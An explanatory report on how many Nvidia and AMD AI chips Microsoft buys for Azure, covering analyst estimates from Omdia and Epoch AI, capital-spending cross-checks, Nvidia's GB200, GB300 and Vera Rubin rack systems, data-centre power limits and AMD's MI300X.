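# Microsoft Azure's purchases of Nvidia and AMD chips for AI

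## How many Nvidia chips Microsoft buys, and how anyone knows

Microsoft is one of the largest buyers of AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. It installs them in the data centres behind Azure, its cloud business, which rents computing power to other organisations. Microsoft told investors that Azure's revenue passed $100 billion in the fiscal year to June 2026. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, supplies most of the chips Microsoft uses, and its smaller rival AMD supplies some of the rest.

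Microsoft does not publish how many chips it buys, and Nvidia does not break its sales down by named customer. The totals that newspapers and researchers quote are estimates, and most of them are based on a few figures from two groups of analysts.

### What the chips are and what Azure does with them

An AI chip does a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work in running an AI model. Nvidia and AMD sell theirs as GPUs, or graphics processing units. The name comes from the video-game hardware on which the design is based, and the industry also calls the chips accelerators. Companies use them for training (making a model from data) and inference (running the finished model for users). Each chip is packaged with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the amount of memory limits how large a model one chip can hold.

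Nvidia releases a new generation of chips about every two years. DCD, a data-centre trade publication, dates the Hopper generation to March 2022. Most customers got it as the H100 and H200, while Chinese buyers got weaker versions, the H800 and H20, because of US export rules. Nvidia had planned to ship the next generation, Blackwell, in the second half of 2024, but production trouble kept deliveries small that year, so a count of Microsoft's 2024 purchases is in effect a count of Hopper chips. By January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, a single Blackwell-generation chip, the B300, brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue, and the H100 brought in less than a tenth. Microsoft now gets much of its Nvidia hardware as complete GB200 and GB300 racks.

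A Blackwell does far more work than a Hopper, so adding their numbers together means little. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's computing power, converts chip counts to H100-equivalents. According to its *AI Chip Owners*, it divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. About 100,000 Blackwells at a data centre in Abilene, Texas, come to roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents.

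Azure rents some of its chips to outside customers, either by the hour or on contracts that run for years. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has long been the most important of these customers and owns very little of the hardware it uses. Microsoft also serves OpenAI's models to Azure's own clients. OpenAI mostly rents on long contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so the chips Microsoft assigns to it tend to stay with it. Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, has promised to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft computing between November 2026 and May 2033, as Herrera reported in *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (2026). Microsoft also uses chips to train its own models and to run AI features in its products, such as the Copilot assistant. Nobody outside the company knows how Microsoft divides its chips among these uses.

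Nearly every estimate of Microsoft's purchases starts from Nvidia's revenue, which Nvidia books when it delivers chips to its direct customer. That customer is often a server maker, such as Foxconn, Dell or Supermicro, which builds the chips into servers and ships them to the cloud company. The cloud company then needs a finished building with power and cooling before it can use the servers.

### Omdia's count for 2024

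The best-known figure comes from Omdia, a technology research firm, which estimated in December 2024 how many Hopper chips the largest buyers had bought that year.

| Buyer | Hopper chips bought in 2024 (Omdia's estimate) |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 |
| ByteDance | about 230,000 |
| Tencent | about 230,000 |
| Meta | 224,000 |
| xAI and Tesla | about 200,000 |
| Amazon | 196,000 |
| Google | 169,000 |
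| Oracle | 125,000 |

The Financial Times, which published the estimate, reported that Microsoft bought more than three times as many chips of this generation as it had in 2023. According to the newspaper, Omdia bases its estimates on disclosed capital spending, server shipments and supply chain information. Nvidia declined to comment on the figures (Confino, *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips*, 2024), and Microsoft's spokesperson talked about partnerships without confirming a number.

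The rows in the table count different Nvidia models. Microsoft's 485,000 are H100s and H200s, according to heise's *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators*, while ByteDance and Tencent bought the H800 and H20, so their second place in the ranking overstates the computing power they got. The table also leaves out chips from other makers, including the 96,000 that Omdia estimated Microsoft had bought from AMD.

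A bigger problem is that the buyers in the table add up to about 1.86 million chips, while Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million Hoppers in 2024. Smaller buyers account for some of the gap. But Epoch AI notes that Omdia's figure for Nvidia's total sales is well below its own, and suggests that Omdia may have counted only part of the year. If so, the estimate of 485,000 for Microsoft is too low. It is 18% of Epoch AI's total, but Epoch AI gives Microsoft a 21% share, which would be about 570,000 chips.

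The dollar figures loosely support the same conclusion. At heise's assumed price of $30,000 a chip, Microsoft's Hoppers cost almost $15 billion. Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the four quarters to January 2025 was about $115 billion, and 21% of that is $24 billion. Networking gear and other server parts would account for some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Despite these doubts, Microsoft still ranks first among American companies, with about twice as many Hoppers bought as any other. People at Nvidia separately told The Information, a technology news site, that Microsoft was their biggest customer that year.

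### From Nvidia's revenue to Microsoft's share

Epoch AI estimates what fraction of Nvidia's data-centre revenue comes from Microsoft, then converts that fraction into a number of chips. It wrote up the method in April 2026, and its estimate of Microsoft's share appears to be the newest public one.

Nvidia tells investors roughly how much of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers as a group, but these figures don't show how much each company buys. For the quarter to July 2024, it attributed roughly 45% of that revenue to cloud providers. Through most of 2025, it attributed about 50% to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* instead put the share from "hyperscalers", the largest operators of data centres, at slightly over 50%. The finance chief explained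 on the investor call that this meant the top five, so the figure now included Meta.

Epoch AI uses outside analysts' figures to divide Nvidia's sales among its customers. Bloomberg's analysts estimated each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue up to January 2025. Omdia counted chips rather than revenue, so Epoch AI rescaled Omdia's counts so that the five hyperscalers together made up 45% of Nvidia's revenue.

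| Company | Bloomberg, share of total revenue | Omdia, rescaled | Epoch AI's rounded average | Share of data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 18% | 19% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 8.4% | 9.5% | 11% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 7.4% | 7% | 8% |
| Google | 5.6% | 6.3% | 7% | 8% |

The Omdia column is only partly independent confirmation of Bloomberg's 19%. Epoch AI chose the 45% to match Bloomberg's total, so Omdia's data support the ratio between Microsoft and the others but provide no independent evidence for the level.

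The last column shows Microsoft's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which is higher than its share of total revenue because Nvidia also sells gaming cards and other products that a hyperscaler presumably does not buy. Data centres typically made up 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, so Microsoft's 19% of the total becomes 21.6% (19% divided by 0.88). Epoch AI gives 21%, which is the result when the average of the two sources is left unrounded.

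No new analyst figures were available for 2025, so Epoch AI chose shares that agreed with Nvidia's statement for each quarter and kept Microsoft's, Meta's and Oracle's spending on Nvidia at roughly 3:2:1, in line with their overall investment. This raised Meta's share to about 13% and Amazon's and Google's to about 9% each, while Microsoft's stayed at 21%. For the January 2026 quarter alone, Epoch AI lowered every hyperscaler's share until the total was 53%. A proportional cut would put Microsoft at about 19%.

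The remaining step is from dollars to chips. Epoch AI sets aside the versions made for China and assumes that Microsoft buys the other models in the same mix as everyone else. It then corrects for price, because a very large customer pays less. Call the ordinary price P, the hyperscalers' discount d and their share of the market h. Hyperscalers pay P(1 − d), and the average price across all buyers is P(1 − hd). A dollar from a hyperscaler therefore buys more chips than an average dollar, by a factor of

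(1 − hd) / (1 − d)

SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reports discounts of 5 to 10%. With h = 0.5 and a 10% discount (d = 0.1), the factor is 0.95 / 0.9, or about 1.06, so Microsoft's 21% of the dollars corresponds to about 22% of the chips. With a 5% discount, the factor is 1.03. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the 21% figure. Epoch AI accounts for that uncertainty by running the whole calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges.

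### Checking the share against Microsoft's spending

Every quarter, Microsoft reports its capital expenditure, which is what it spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers, but it does not say how much of that goes on AI chips. The total is still a better guide to Nvidia purchases at Microsoft than at Google or Amazon, because those two spend large sums on chips they design themselves, while Microsoft's own chip programme is minor.

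Epoch AI used Microsoft's capital expenditure in two ways. First, it calculated what a 21% share would have cost Microsoft and compared that with the company's total capital expenditure. The ratio rose through 2023 and reached about 30% in 2024, which is plausible for a company shifting its budget towards AI. Second, it estimated Nvidia purchases directly from capital expenditure and got about 18% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for 2025. Epoch AI regards 18% and 21% as consistent, which seems fair given how rough both estimates are. The difference is still about $6 billion of Nvidia's roughly $194 billion in data-centre revenue over the four quarters to January 2026.

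Both companies have grown a good deal since. Converge Digest reported that Microsoft's capital expenditure rose from $20.0 billion in the September quarter of 2024 to $34.9 billion in the same quarter of 2025. In the September quarter of 2026 it was $45.2 billion, nearly half of the company's revenue. Microsoft had forecast more than $50 billion, as Bishop reported in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (2026).

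Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, expects capital spending of more than $50 billion in the December quarter and about $170 billion for the fiscal year to June 2027, according to TMTPost's *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长*. Capacity from third parties has arrived late, and Hood expects spending growth to pick up in the second half of the fiscal year as it comes in. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the first two quarters would total more than $95 billion, leaving less than $75 billion for the second half. Perhaps the annual figure excludes something the quarterly figures include, such as leases.

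Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its latest quarter, the three months to 25 October 2026, of which $107.6 billion, or 93%, came from data centres. A 21% share of that data-centre revenue would be $22.6 billion, or half of Microsoft's capital expenditure in the September quarter. This figure is an illustration, not an estimate of what Microsoft bought.

Microsoft could have spent half of its quarterly total on Nvidia chips, but that is near the top of the possible range. A year earlier, Hood said that roughly half of the quarter's spending had gone on short-lived assets, which CIO Dive describes as GPUs and CPUs (general-purpose processors) for Azure, AI products and research, along with replacements for older servers and network equipment. If that proportion still held, a 21% share would take the whole category and leave nothing for CPUs or for AMD, though the proportion may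 well have risen since.

The change over the year is harder to reconcile with the 21% figure. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew by 110%, while Microsoft's capital expenditure grew by about 30%. At a constant 21%, Microsoft's spending with Nvidia would have risen by $11.8 billion, from $10.8 billion to $22.6 billion. Its total capital expenditure rose by only $10.3 billion, so the rest of that budget would have had to shrink. That could have happened, since the late third-party capacity pushed some costs into 2027. But a share that has fallen a few points since 2025 fits these figures better, and Epoch AI's adjustment for January 2026 is already in that direction.

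Microsoft therefore cannot have accounted for more than 42% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in the quarter, because its Nvidia purchases would then have exceeded its total spending, unless the two companies book their deals at very different times. The spending figures cannot show whether the share was, say, 12% or 21%.

Nvidia's accounts provide another limit on estimates of Microsoft's purchases. Since early 2026 the company has separately reported "Hyperscale" revenue, which Nvidia (2026) defines as revenue from the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies. It came to $48.7 billion out of $89.0 billion in the July quarter. An automated digest of the October filing, secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), gives $60.1 billion. If Microsoft accounted for 21% of data-centre revenue, it would account for 38% of that hyperscale revenue, close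 to its share of the group in the analysts' figures for 2024.

In mid-2026, however, Nvidia moved one company, which it did not name, into its Hyperscale category and restated the earlier quarters. This raised Hyperscale revenue for the January 2026 quarter from $33.8 billion, or 54% of data-centre revenue, to $42.2 billion, or 68%. The 14-point increase is two-thirds of the share that Epoch AI assigns to Microsoft.

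### Chips sold and chips running

Even Microsoft's exact share of Nvidia's revenue would not show how many chips are in use in Azure. Much of the hardware passes through server makers, so Nvidia has to use purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data to estimate where it ends up. About a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026 came from customers with headquarters in Taiwan, and it estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from them was attributable to buyers in the United States and Europe. The statements about hyperscalers that Epoch AI relies on presumably involve similar estimates.

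Epoch AI also does not adjust its hyperscaler figures for the time a server spends in assembly and transit, and installation can take weeks or months more. It did model the delay for CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI chips and publishes much more about its equipment than Microsoft does. The typical gap between Nvidia selling a chip and CoreWeave having it working fell from a full quarter in early 2025 to about five weeks by the end of that year.

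Sales are growing so fast that a lag of one quarter changes the estimate. If Microsoft's September spending paid for chips that Nvidia had booked three months earlier, a 21% share would be $18.7 billion, or 41% of capital expenditure, instead of $22.6 billion, or half.

Leases make Microsoft's capital expenditure a less reliable guide to its chip purchases. When Microsoft signs a long lease on a data centre, the full value of the lease can count as capital expenditure in the quarter when the lease begins. Of the $34.9 billion in the September quarter of 2025, $11.1 billion came from such leases, for sites that Microsoft expects to earn money from over 15 years or more. Capital expenditure will therefore jump in a quarter with several new leases, even if chip purchases are flat. Microsoft also rents some installed chips from companies like CoreWeave, and Epoch AI's figures count those chips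 as the rental company's even while Azure's customers are using them.

Better data on current purchases may not come soon. Nvidia began shipping its newest racks, called Vera Rubin, in the October 2026 quarter, and Azure was among the first clouds to run them. But Nvidia did not say how many it shipped or at what average price, as Blackwood noted in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (2026).

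Microsoft also needs electricity to run the chips it receives. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, said in December 2024 that the company was no longer short of chips but was short of power. In October 2025, Hood expected Azure's capacity shortage to last until at least June 2026.

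## Nvidia's rack-scale systems on Azure: GB200, GB300 and Vera Rubin

Microsoft's Hopper chips mostly came in servers of eight GPUs. Since late 2024, Microsoft has also been installing Nvidia's NVL72 systems, in which 72 GPUs fill a whole rack and work almost as one chip. These racks need far more power and cooling than older servers, which is partly why chips can sit unused after Microsoft buys them.

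### Why Nvidia moved to 72-GPU racks

The largest AI models don't fit on one chip. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up a terabyte at one byte per parameter. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so even a server with eight of them holds only 640 gigabytes. The operator has to divide the model among more chips, and those chips have to exchange data constantly.

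One common way to split a model across GPUs is to cut each layer into slices and put one slice on each GPU. Each GPU multiplies its slice by the input to get a partial result, and the GPUs must combine these results before starting the next layer. A large model has dozens of layers, and the GPUs repeat this exchange at each one for every word or piece of a word the model produces. If the links between the GPUs are slow, the GPUs are idle much of the time.

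NVLink, Nvidia's fast interconnect, joins the GPUs within an eight-GPU server, but data leaving the server has to use a slower network. The NVL72 extends NVLink to 72 GPUs, so an operator can spread a model over nine times as many chips before needing the slower network.

### Inside a GB300 rack

The GB300 NVL72 is a rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs and 36 of its Grace CPUs. Azure rents out each rack as 18 virtual machines with four GPUs each.

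According to Microsoft, NVLink carries up to 130 terabytes a second inside the rack, or 1.8 terabytes a second for each GPU. Between racks, an InfiniBand network carries 800 gigabits (0.1 terabytes) a second per GPU. NVLink is about nine times as fast in each direction. The quoted per-GPU figures differ by a factor of 18 because Nvidia's NVLink figure adds incoming and outgoing data together, while the InfiniBand figure counts one direction.

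Microsoft laid out the InfiniBand network so that all the GPUs can send data at full speed at once. During training, the GPUs regularly add up the corrections each has calculated for the model. Nvidia's network switches can do this addition as the data passes through, which doubles the effective speed of the network for that step.

Microsoft also advertises 37 terabytes of "fast memory" per rack. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft deploys world's first 'supercomputer-scale' GB300 NVL72 Azure cluster*, 20 terabytes of this is HBM on the GPUs, and the other 17 is slower memory attached to the CPUs. The HBM alone could hold the trillion-parameter model about twenty times, but operators need much of that space for other data, such as the data stored about each user's conversation while the model is answering.

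A rack draws up to about 136 kilowatts, according to Microsoft's head of cloud hardware, Waqar (2025), in *Reimagining AI at scale*. That is about 20% more than a GB200 rack. Fans alone would struggle to remove so much heat from such a small space, so a mixture of water and glycol flows through metal plates on the chips. Microsoft connects the rack to chilled water where the building has it. In air-cooled buildings, a heat exchanger works like a car radiator and releases the heat into the room.

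The heat exchangers let Microsoft use data centres it built for older servers, but they take up a lot of floor space. When Microsoft showed its first GB200 rack in October 2024, ServeTheHome noted that the cooling unit took up twice as much aisle space as the computing rack.

### The first GB200 racks

In August 2024, Nvidia told Microsoft that the most advanced Blackwell models would be delayed. Fortune (2024), citing The Information, attributed the delay to design flaws and reported that large shipments would not come until early 2025.

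On 8 October 2024, Azure announced on X that it was the first cloud running Nvidia's Blackwell system. According to a Tom's Hardware report cited by SDxCentral, Azure had at least one rack with GB200 chips, but it was not an NVL72. In November, Microsoft offered GB200 machines to selected partners in a "limited private preview" (MattVegas, 2024, *Microsoft adopts NVIDIA Blackwell to power the next frontier of AI supercomputing*).

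In January 2025, The Information reported that the first Blackwell racks were overheating and had faults in the connections between chips. It cited three people at suppliers and two customers, and added that such defects are not unusual in a new type of chip. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion worth of the racks and had since cut some of those orders, according to Bajwa's *Nvidia's biggest customers delaying orders of latest AI racks, The Information reports* (2025). Nvidia declined to comment. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had denied earlier reports of overheating in tests.

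Microsoft had planned to install at least 50,000 Blackwell chips at a site in Phoenix. When delays emerged, OpenAI asked for Hopper chips instead. It is unclear how much of its order Microsoft cut, or whether the Phoenix chips simply arrived later.

Microsoft eventually got the racks working, and by October 2025 it and OpenAI were training and running models on large clusters of GB200s. But Azure's early start had not given it a lasting lead. According to Epoch AI, the specialist cloud company CoreWeave had made the GB200 NVL72 generally available in February 2025.

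### The GB300 cluster of October 2025

On 9 October 2025, Microsoft announced a GB300 cluster for OpenAI. Nvidia's *Microsoft Azure Unveils World's First NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Supercomputing Cluster for OpenAI* gives its size as 4,608 GPUs, which is 64 racks of 72. Microsoft described the cluster as having "more than 4,600 NVIDIA GB300 NVL72", which is wrong if read literally, because it would mean 4,600 racks, or about 331,000 GPUs.

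| | Per GPU | Per rack | Whole cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 1 | 72 | 4,608 |
| HBM | 288 GB | 20.7 TB | 1,327 TB |
| Power for computing equipment | 2.26 kW | 163 kW | 10.4 MW |
| H100-equivalents | 2.5 | 180 | 11,520 |

The power figures use Epoch AI's per-GPU estimate, which includes a share of the data centre's other computing equipment. Waqar's figure of 136 kilowatts covers only the rack and gives 8.7 megawatts for the cluster, so about 10 megawatts is a reasonable total before cooling.

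In H100-equivalents, the cluster amounts to 2.4% of the 485,000 Hoppers that Omdia attributed to Microsoft for 2024. This conversion slightly understates the new chips' performance because it is based on 8-bit speed, while Blackwell Ultra's main improvement over the original Blackwell is in 4-bit arithmetic, which is useful for running models. Nvidia reports that Blackwell Ultra produces up to five times as much output per GPU as Hopper when running DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. If OpenAI's models gained as much, the cluster could replace about 23,000 Hoppers, which is still less than 5% of Omdia's figure.

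CoreWeave had already announced a GB300 installation on 3 July 2025, calling itself the first AI cloud provider to deploy the system (CoreWeave, 2025). The installation was a single rack, judging by ServeTheHome's *Dell and CoreWeave Show Off First NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Rack*. Microsoft claimed to have the first "at-scale production cluster" but did not define "at scale".

CoreWeave may have had more GB300s in total by October. By Epoch AI's account, it added 120 megawatts of capacity in the September quarter, more than eleven times what Microsoft's cluster needed. CoreWeave did not disclose how much of that went to GB300s, or whether any of them formed a single large cluster. Microsoft's claim is believable for one large cluster, but it is not evidence that Microsoft had more GB300s than anyone else.

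OpenAI probably benefited most from the early access. Nvidia describes the cluster as purpose-built for OpenAI's inference, and reasoning models need a lot of computing power for inference because they produce a lot of text before they answer. But the cluster can only have been a small part of OpenAI's computing power, because Oracle's site in Abilene, which serves OpenAI, had more than twenty times as many Blackwells by September 2025.

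Microsoft probably benefited mainly from OpenAI's business and some practice with the new racks. It later told investors that, in its largest regions, it had nearly halved the time between receiving a GPU and putting it to use over the year to June 2026. Early experience with the GB300 may have helped, though Microsoft did not say so.

Microsoft also promised to support training models with "hundreds of trillions of parameters". This cluster is too small to train such models with standard methods, which need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. A model with 200 trillion parameters would need 3,200 terabytes, and the cluster has about 2,400, even counting the slower CPU memory. The promise makes sense only for the larger clusters that Microsoft was planning.

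### How far Microsoft has got with Blackwell Ultra

Microsoft called the October cluster "the first of many" and planned to install hundreds of thousands of Blackwell Ultra GPUs around the world. Even 200,000 would fill about 2,800 racks, or 43 clusters of the same size. Microsoft did not give a deadline and has not published a count of how many it has installed so far.

Nvidia's sales suggest that Microsoft bought GB300s quickly. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026 was about $62 billion, and Epoch AI's method gives Microsoft roughly 19% of it, or almost $12 billion. Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 rack costs less than $50,000 per GPU. If GB300s cost about the same, that would buy some 235,000 GPUs. Blackwell Ultra accounted for most of Nvidia's AI revenue by then, so Microsoft could have bought more than 100,000 GB300 GPUs in that quarter, and it probably passed 200,000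 in the first half of 2026. This is a rough estimate, and it counts purchases rather than working chips.

Microsoft is adding enough electrical capacity for the plan. It told investors in July 2026 that it had added another gigawatt in the June quarter, which could run about 440,000 Blackwell Ultras if they used all of it. Microsoft also needs power for cooling and ordinary servers.

Azure has also run jobs too large for the October cluster. In a recent round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark, it trained a model on 10,240 GPUs in GB200 racks, as Salvator reported in *NVIDIA and Microsoft Expand Accelerated Computing From Azure to Windows PCs* (2026). Azure's run was the largest entry in the round.

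### Vera Rubin

The Vera Rubin NVL72 keeps the 72-GPU design but uses a new GPU, Rubin, and a new CPU, Vera. Microsoft (2026) says it was the first cloud provider to start one up for validation, in March 2026. *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that racks were also running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud and Oracle by 22 July. These were presumably early units, since Nvidia dates its first shipments to the quarter that began a few days later.

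Microsoft installed its first production Vera Rubin systems in August. Nadella posted photographs of a delivery, and ServerNews' *Фото дня* (2026) reported that a rack weighs about 1.8 tonnes. In November, Nvidia still described Azure's Vera Rubin service as a preview, although the two companies were opening it to more customers. Neither company has published the number of racks in Azure, so Microsoft's lead of a few months in testing doesn't show what share of the new chips it has.

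### Why chips wait for power and buildings

In November 2025, Nadella said on a podcast that Microsoft could end up with "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". He said his problem at the time was a lack of "warm shells", not the supply of chips. Tom's Hardware explains warm shells as data-centre buildings that have power and the other essentials but no computers yet.

Chips can arrive within months of an order, but a new data centre often takes years to plan, build and connect to the grid. A company that orders both at once will have the chips first, but if it waits for the building before ordering chips, it may lose its place in the queue. The NVL72 makes the timing harder because each rack needs so much power. About 60 GB300 racks use all the power in a building with 10 megawatts for computing.

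Microsoft may have caused part of the shortage. SemiAnalysis describes a "Big Pause" after Microsoft's rush to build and lease data centres in 2023 and 2024. Fewer new projects during the pause would mean fewer finished buildings a year or two later.

By the time of Nadella's remarks, Microsoft was already expanding quickly again. It planned to increase its AI capacity by more than 80% in the fiscal year to June 2026 and to roughly double its data-centre footprint in two years (Microsoft, 2025). Its Fairwater site in Wisconsin was to open in 2026 and grow to two gigawatts. In July 2026, Microsoft reported that it had added 88 data centres over the fiscal year, 31 of them in the last quarter, and was still on course to double its capacity.

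Microsoft's spending has also shifted from buildings towards equipment. Short-lived assets such as chips rose from about half of capital expenditure in the September quarter of 2025 to two-thirds in the June quarter of 2026. They reached about three-quarters in the next quarter, according to 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). One explanation is that it now has more finished buildings to fill, but rising component prices also raised the share.

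This shift makes Epoch AI's 21% share more plausible for the latest quarter. Three-quarters of $45.2 billion gives an equipment budget of about $34 billion. Spending $22.6 billion on Nvidia hardware would use two-thirds of that and leave room for CPUs and AMD chips.

The shortage has not ended. Wheatley reported in *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (2026) that Azure's revenue grew 48% in the September quarter of 2026 despite delays at some outside providers. Microsoft has responded in part by getting more work out of the chips it has already installed. In the September quarter of 2025, it raised the output per GPU of two widely used OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, by more than 30%. In October 2026, Hood again credited engineers with freeing up computing capacity, but she said customers still wanted more than Microsoft could supply.

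## AMD accelerators on Azure: from the MI300X to Helios

AMD is the only company besides Nvidia that sells Microsoft large numbers of GPUs for AI. Azure has publicly offered or announced machines with two AMD chips: the MI300X, from 2023, and the MI455X, which arrived in the second half of 2026 in 72-GPU racks called Helios.

### Why Microsoft wants a second supplier

Nvidia can charge high prices because its customers have few alternatives. eWeek's *AMD Takes On Nvidia With Helios AI Platform* puts Nvidia's share of the data-centre GPU market at more than 95%. The Decoder's *Nvidia's grip on AI chips weakens as Microsoft turns to AMD* describes Nvidia's pricing power as considerable despite growing competition.

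Microsoft can use AMD to negotiate lower prices with Nvidia even if it buys fairly little from AMD, as long as its threat to buy more is believable. If Microsoft spends $22.6 billion a quarter with Nvidia, as a 21% share would imply, each 1% price cut would save it about $226 million a quarter. Hyperscalers already get a discount, but that may be because of the size of their orders rather than competition from AMD.

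AMD could also supply chips when Nvidia runs short, but only if it has some to spare. *Microsoft Taps AMD For At Scale AI CPU And GPU Clusters* (Morgan, 2026) reported in July 2026 that both companies had already sold every GPU they could make for the rest of the year. Both rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, so a problem there would affect both. More chips also don't help when Microsoft is short of the power and buildings needed to run them.

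Microsoft says it uses several kinds of chips to get the best performance, cost and energy efficiency, and to give customers a choice. Besides AMD's chips, its alternative to Nvidia is its own Maia line. Microsoft expects the newest Maia chip to produce 40% more output per watt than leading GPU systems, according to Kishan (2026), in *Ignite 2026*.

### The cost of moving from CUDA to ROCm

Most AI software was first written for CUDA, Nvidia's set of programming tools and ready-made routines for GPUs. CUDA programs don't run on AMD chips without changes. AMD's equivalent is ROCm, which is open source.

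Many developers never write CUDA code. They describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls the right routines for the installed chip, so the same model code often works on both Nvidia and AMD GPUs. Problems usually arise in kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on the GPU. Engineers write the fastest kernels by hand for a particular chip. AMD has a tool that translates CUDA code, but the result may still need fixing or tuning. For example, Nvidia GPUs run threads in groups of 32 and the MI300X runs them in groups of 64, so a kernel that depends on groups of 32 can fail or run slowly on the MI300X.

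Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, was one of the first to use MI300X machines on Azure. Charest (2024) writes in *Introducing the new Azure AI infrastructure VM series ND MI300X v5* that Hugging Face moved its models over "without any code changes", while AMD (2024) says the move took a month. Both could be true if the model code stayed the same and the month went on testing and tuning, in which case even an easy move took some work.

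SemiAnalysis had a much worse experience when it tested the MI300X for training in late 2024. Numerous bugs in AMD's software kept the chip well below its rated speed, and SemiAnalysis needed help from AMD's engineers to get better results. Its 2025 inference tests were more favourable to AMD. For companies that owned their chips, AMD's gave more output per dollar on some workloads and Nvidia's did on others.

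Microsoft can justify the work of switching to AMD chips more easily than most companies. It runs a few OpenAI models for a very large number of users, so tuning each model once benefits all of its users. Customers who reach those models through Azure's services don't have to know which chip runs them. This is probably why Microsoft has used AMD chips mainly for inference.

Moving AI software from Nvidia's chips to AMD's may be getting easier. According to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026), Anthropic's Claude models will help write and optimise ROCm software. AMD is also working with OpenAI on Triton, a language for writing kernels that can run on both AMD and Nvidia chips.

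### The MI300X machine and its memory

Azure previewed its MI300X machine, the ND MI300X v5, in November 2023 and made it generally available on 21 May 2024. It has eight GPUs with 192 GB of memory each, or about 1.5 TB in all, which is enough for a trillion-parameter model that doesn't fit in a server with eight H100s.

Microsoft didn't have to design a new server for the MI300X. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, describes the machine as the same platform as Azure's H100 server, with an AMD board in place of Nvidia's GPU board. It has Intel CPUs, and its Nvidia network cards give each GPU its own 400-gigabit InfiniBand link. Nvidia therefore still made money when Microsoft bought an AMD machine.

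The MI300X's main advantage over the H100 was memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, needs 140 GB to store them. An H100 has 80 GB, so the operator has to split the model across two. One MI300X can hold the whole model with 52 GB left over.

The memory left after loading the model limits how many users the chip can serve at once, because the model stores data about every token (a word or piece of a word) in each conversation. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and each layer stores two sets of 1,024 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that is about 0.33 megabytes per token, or 2.6 GB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. One MI300X has room for 19 such conversations. Two H100s together have only 20 GB left, enough for seven. Real systems fit somewhat fewer, since other software needs memory too.

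Memory speed also matters, because the GPU has to read all the weights to produce each new token. Each read can serve many users, but no user gets tokens faster than the GPU can read the weights. The MI300X reads 5.3 terabytes a second, so it needs at least 26 milliseconds to read 140 GB of weights, which limits each conversation to about 38 tokens a second. Two H100s together could reach about 48, ignoring the time they spend exchanging data.

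This advantage depends on the model and the Nvidia chip being compared. At one byte per parameter, the same model needs 70 GB and just fits on a single H100. Nvidia's later chips also have more memory, with 288 GB on Blackwell Ultra.

### What Azure used the MI300X for

Microsoft used the MI300X mainly for its own services. AMD said in May 2024 that the chips were running Azure OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 services, and Charest says Microsoft had optimised GPT-4 Turbo for them. They also supported Microsoft 365 Copilot, including its chat, Word and Teams features.

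AMD and Microsoft both claimed that the MI300X offered "leading" price-performance on OpenAI's models, but neither gave figures or said what they were comparing it with. Charest also reports that Hugging Face's models ran two to three times as fast on the MI300X as on the MI250, an older AMD chip. That result doesn't show how the MI300X compares with Nvidia's H100.

Outside customers seem to have had trouble getting the machines. The launch announcement listed two regions, Canada Central and Sweden Central. In the comments below it, one user in each region wrote that Azure had turned down their request because of high demand. A few comments can't show how common this was, but they fit Charest's statement that Microsoft built the machines for its own AI services.

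### How many MI300Xs Microsoft bought

Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 96,000 AMD chips in 2024, about 30% of all MI300X sales according to Epoch AI. Omdia put Meta's share at about 50% and Oracle's at just over 10%. These figures imply total sales of about 320,000 chips, including about 160,000 to Meta.

| Microsoft's purchases in 2024 | AMD MI300X | Nvidia Hopper | AMD's share of the two |
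|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 96,000 | 485,000 | 17% |
| H100-equivalents | about 127,000 | 485,000 | 21% |
| Memory, in petabytes | 18 | 39 to 68 | 21% to 32% |

The second row uses the chips' rated 8-bit speeds, by which one MI300X equals about 1.3 H100s. The real figure was probably lower for many jobs because of the software problems SemiAnalysis found. Hopper's memory is given as a range because Omdia's count combines H100s and H200s. The low end is for all H100s and the high end is for all H200s.

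In dollars, AMD's share was much smaller. AMD reported a little over $5 billion in revenue from its AI GPUs in 2024. Thirty percent of that is about $1.5 billion, compared with roughly $24 billion for Nvidia hardware, including networking gear.

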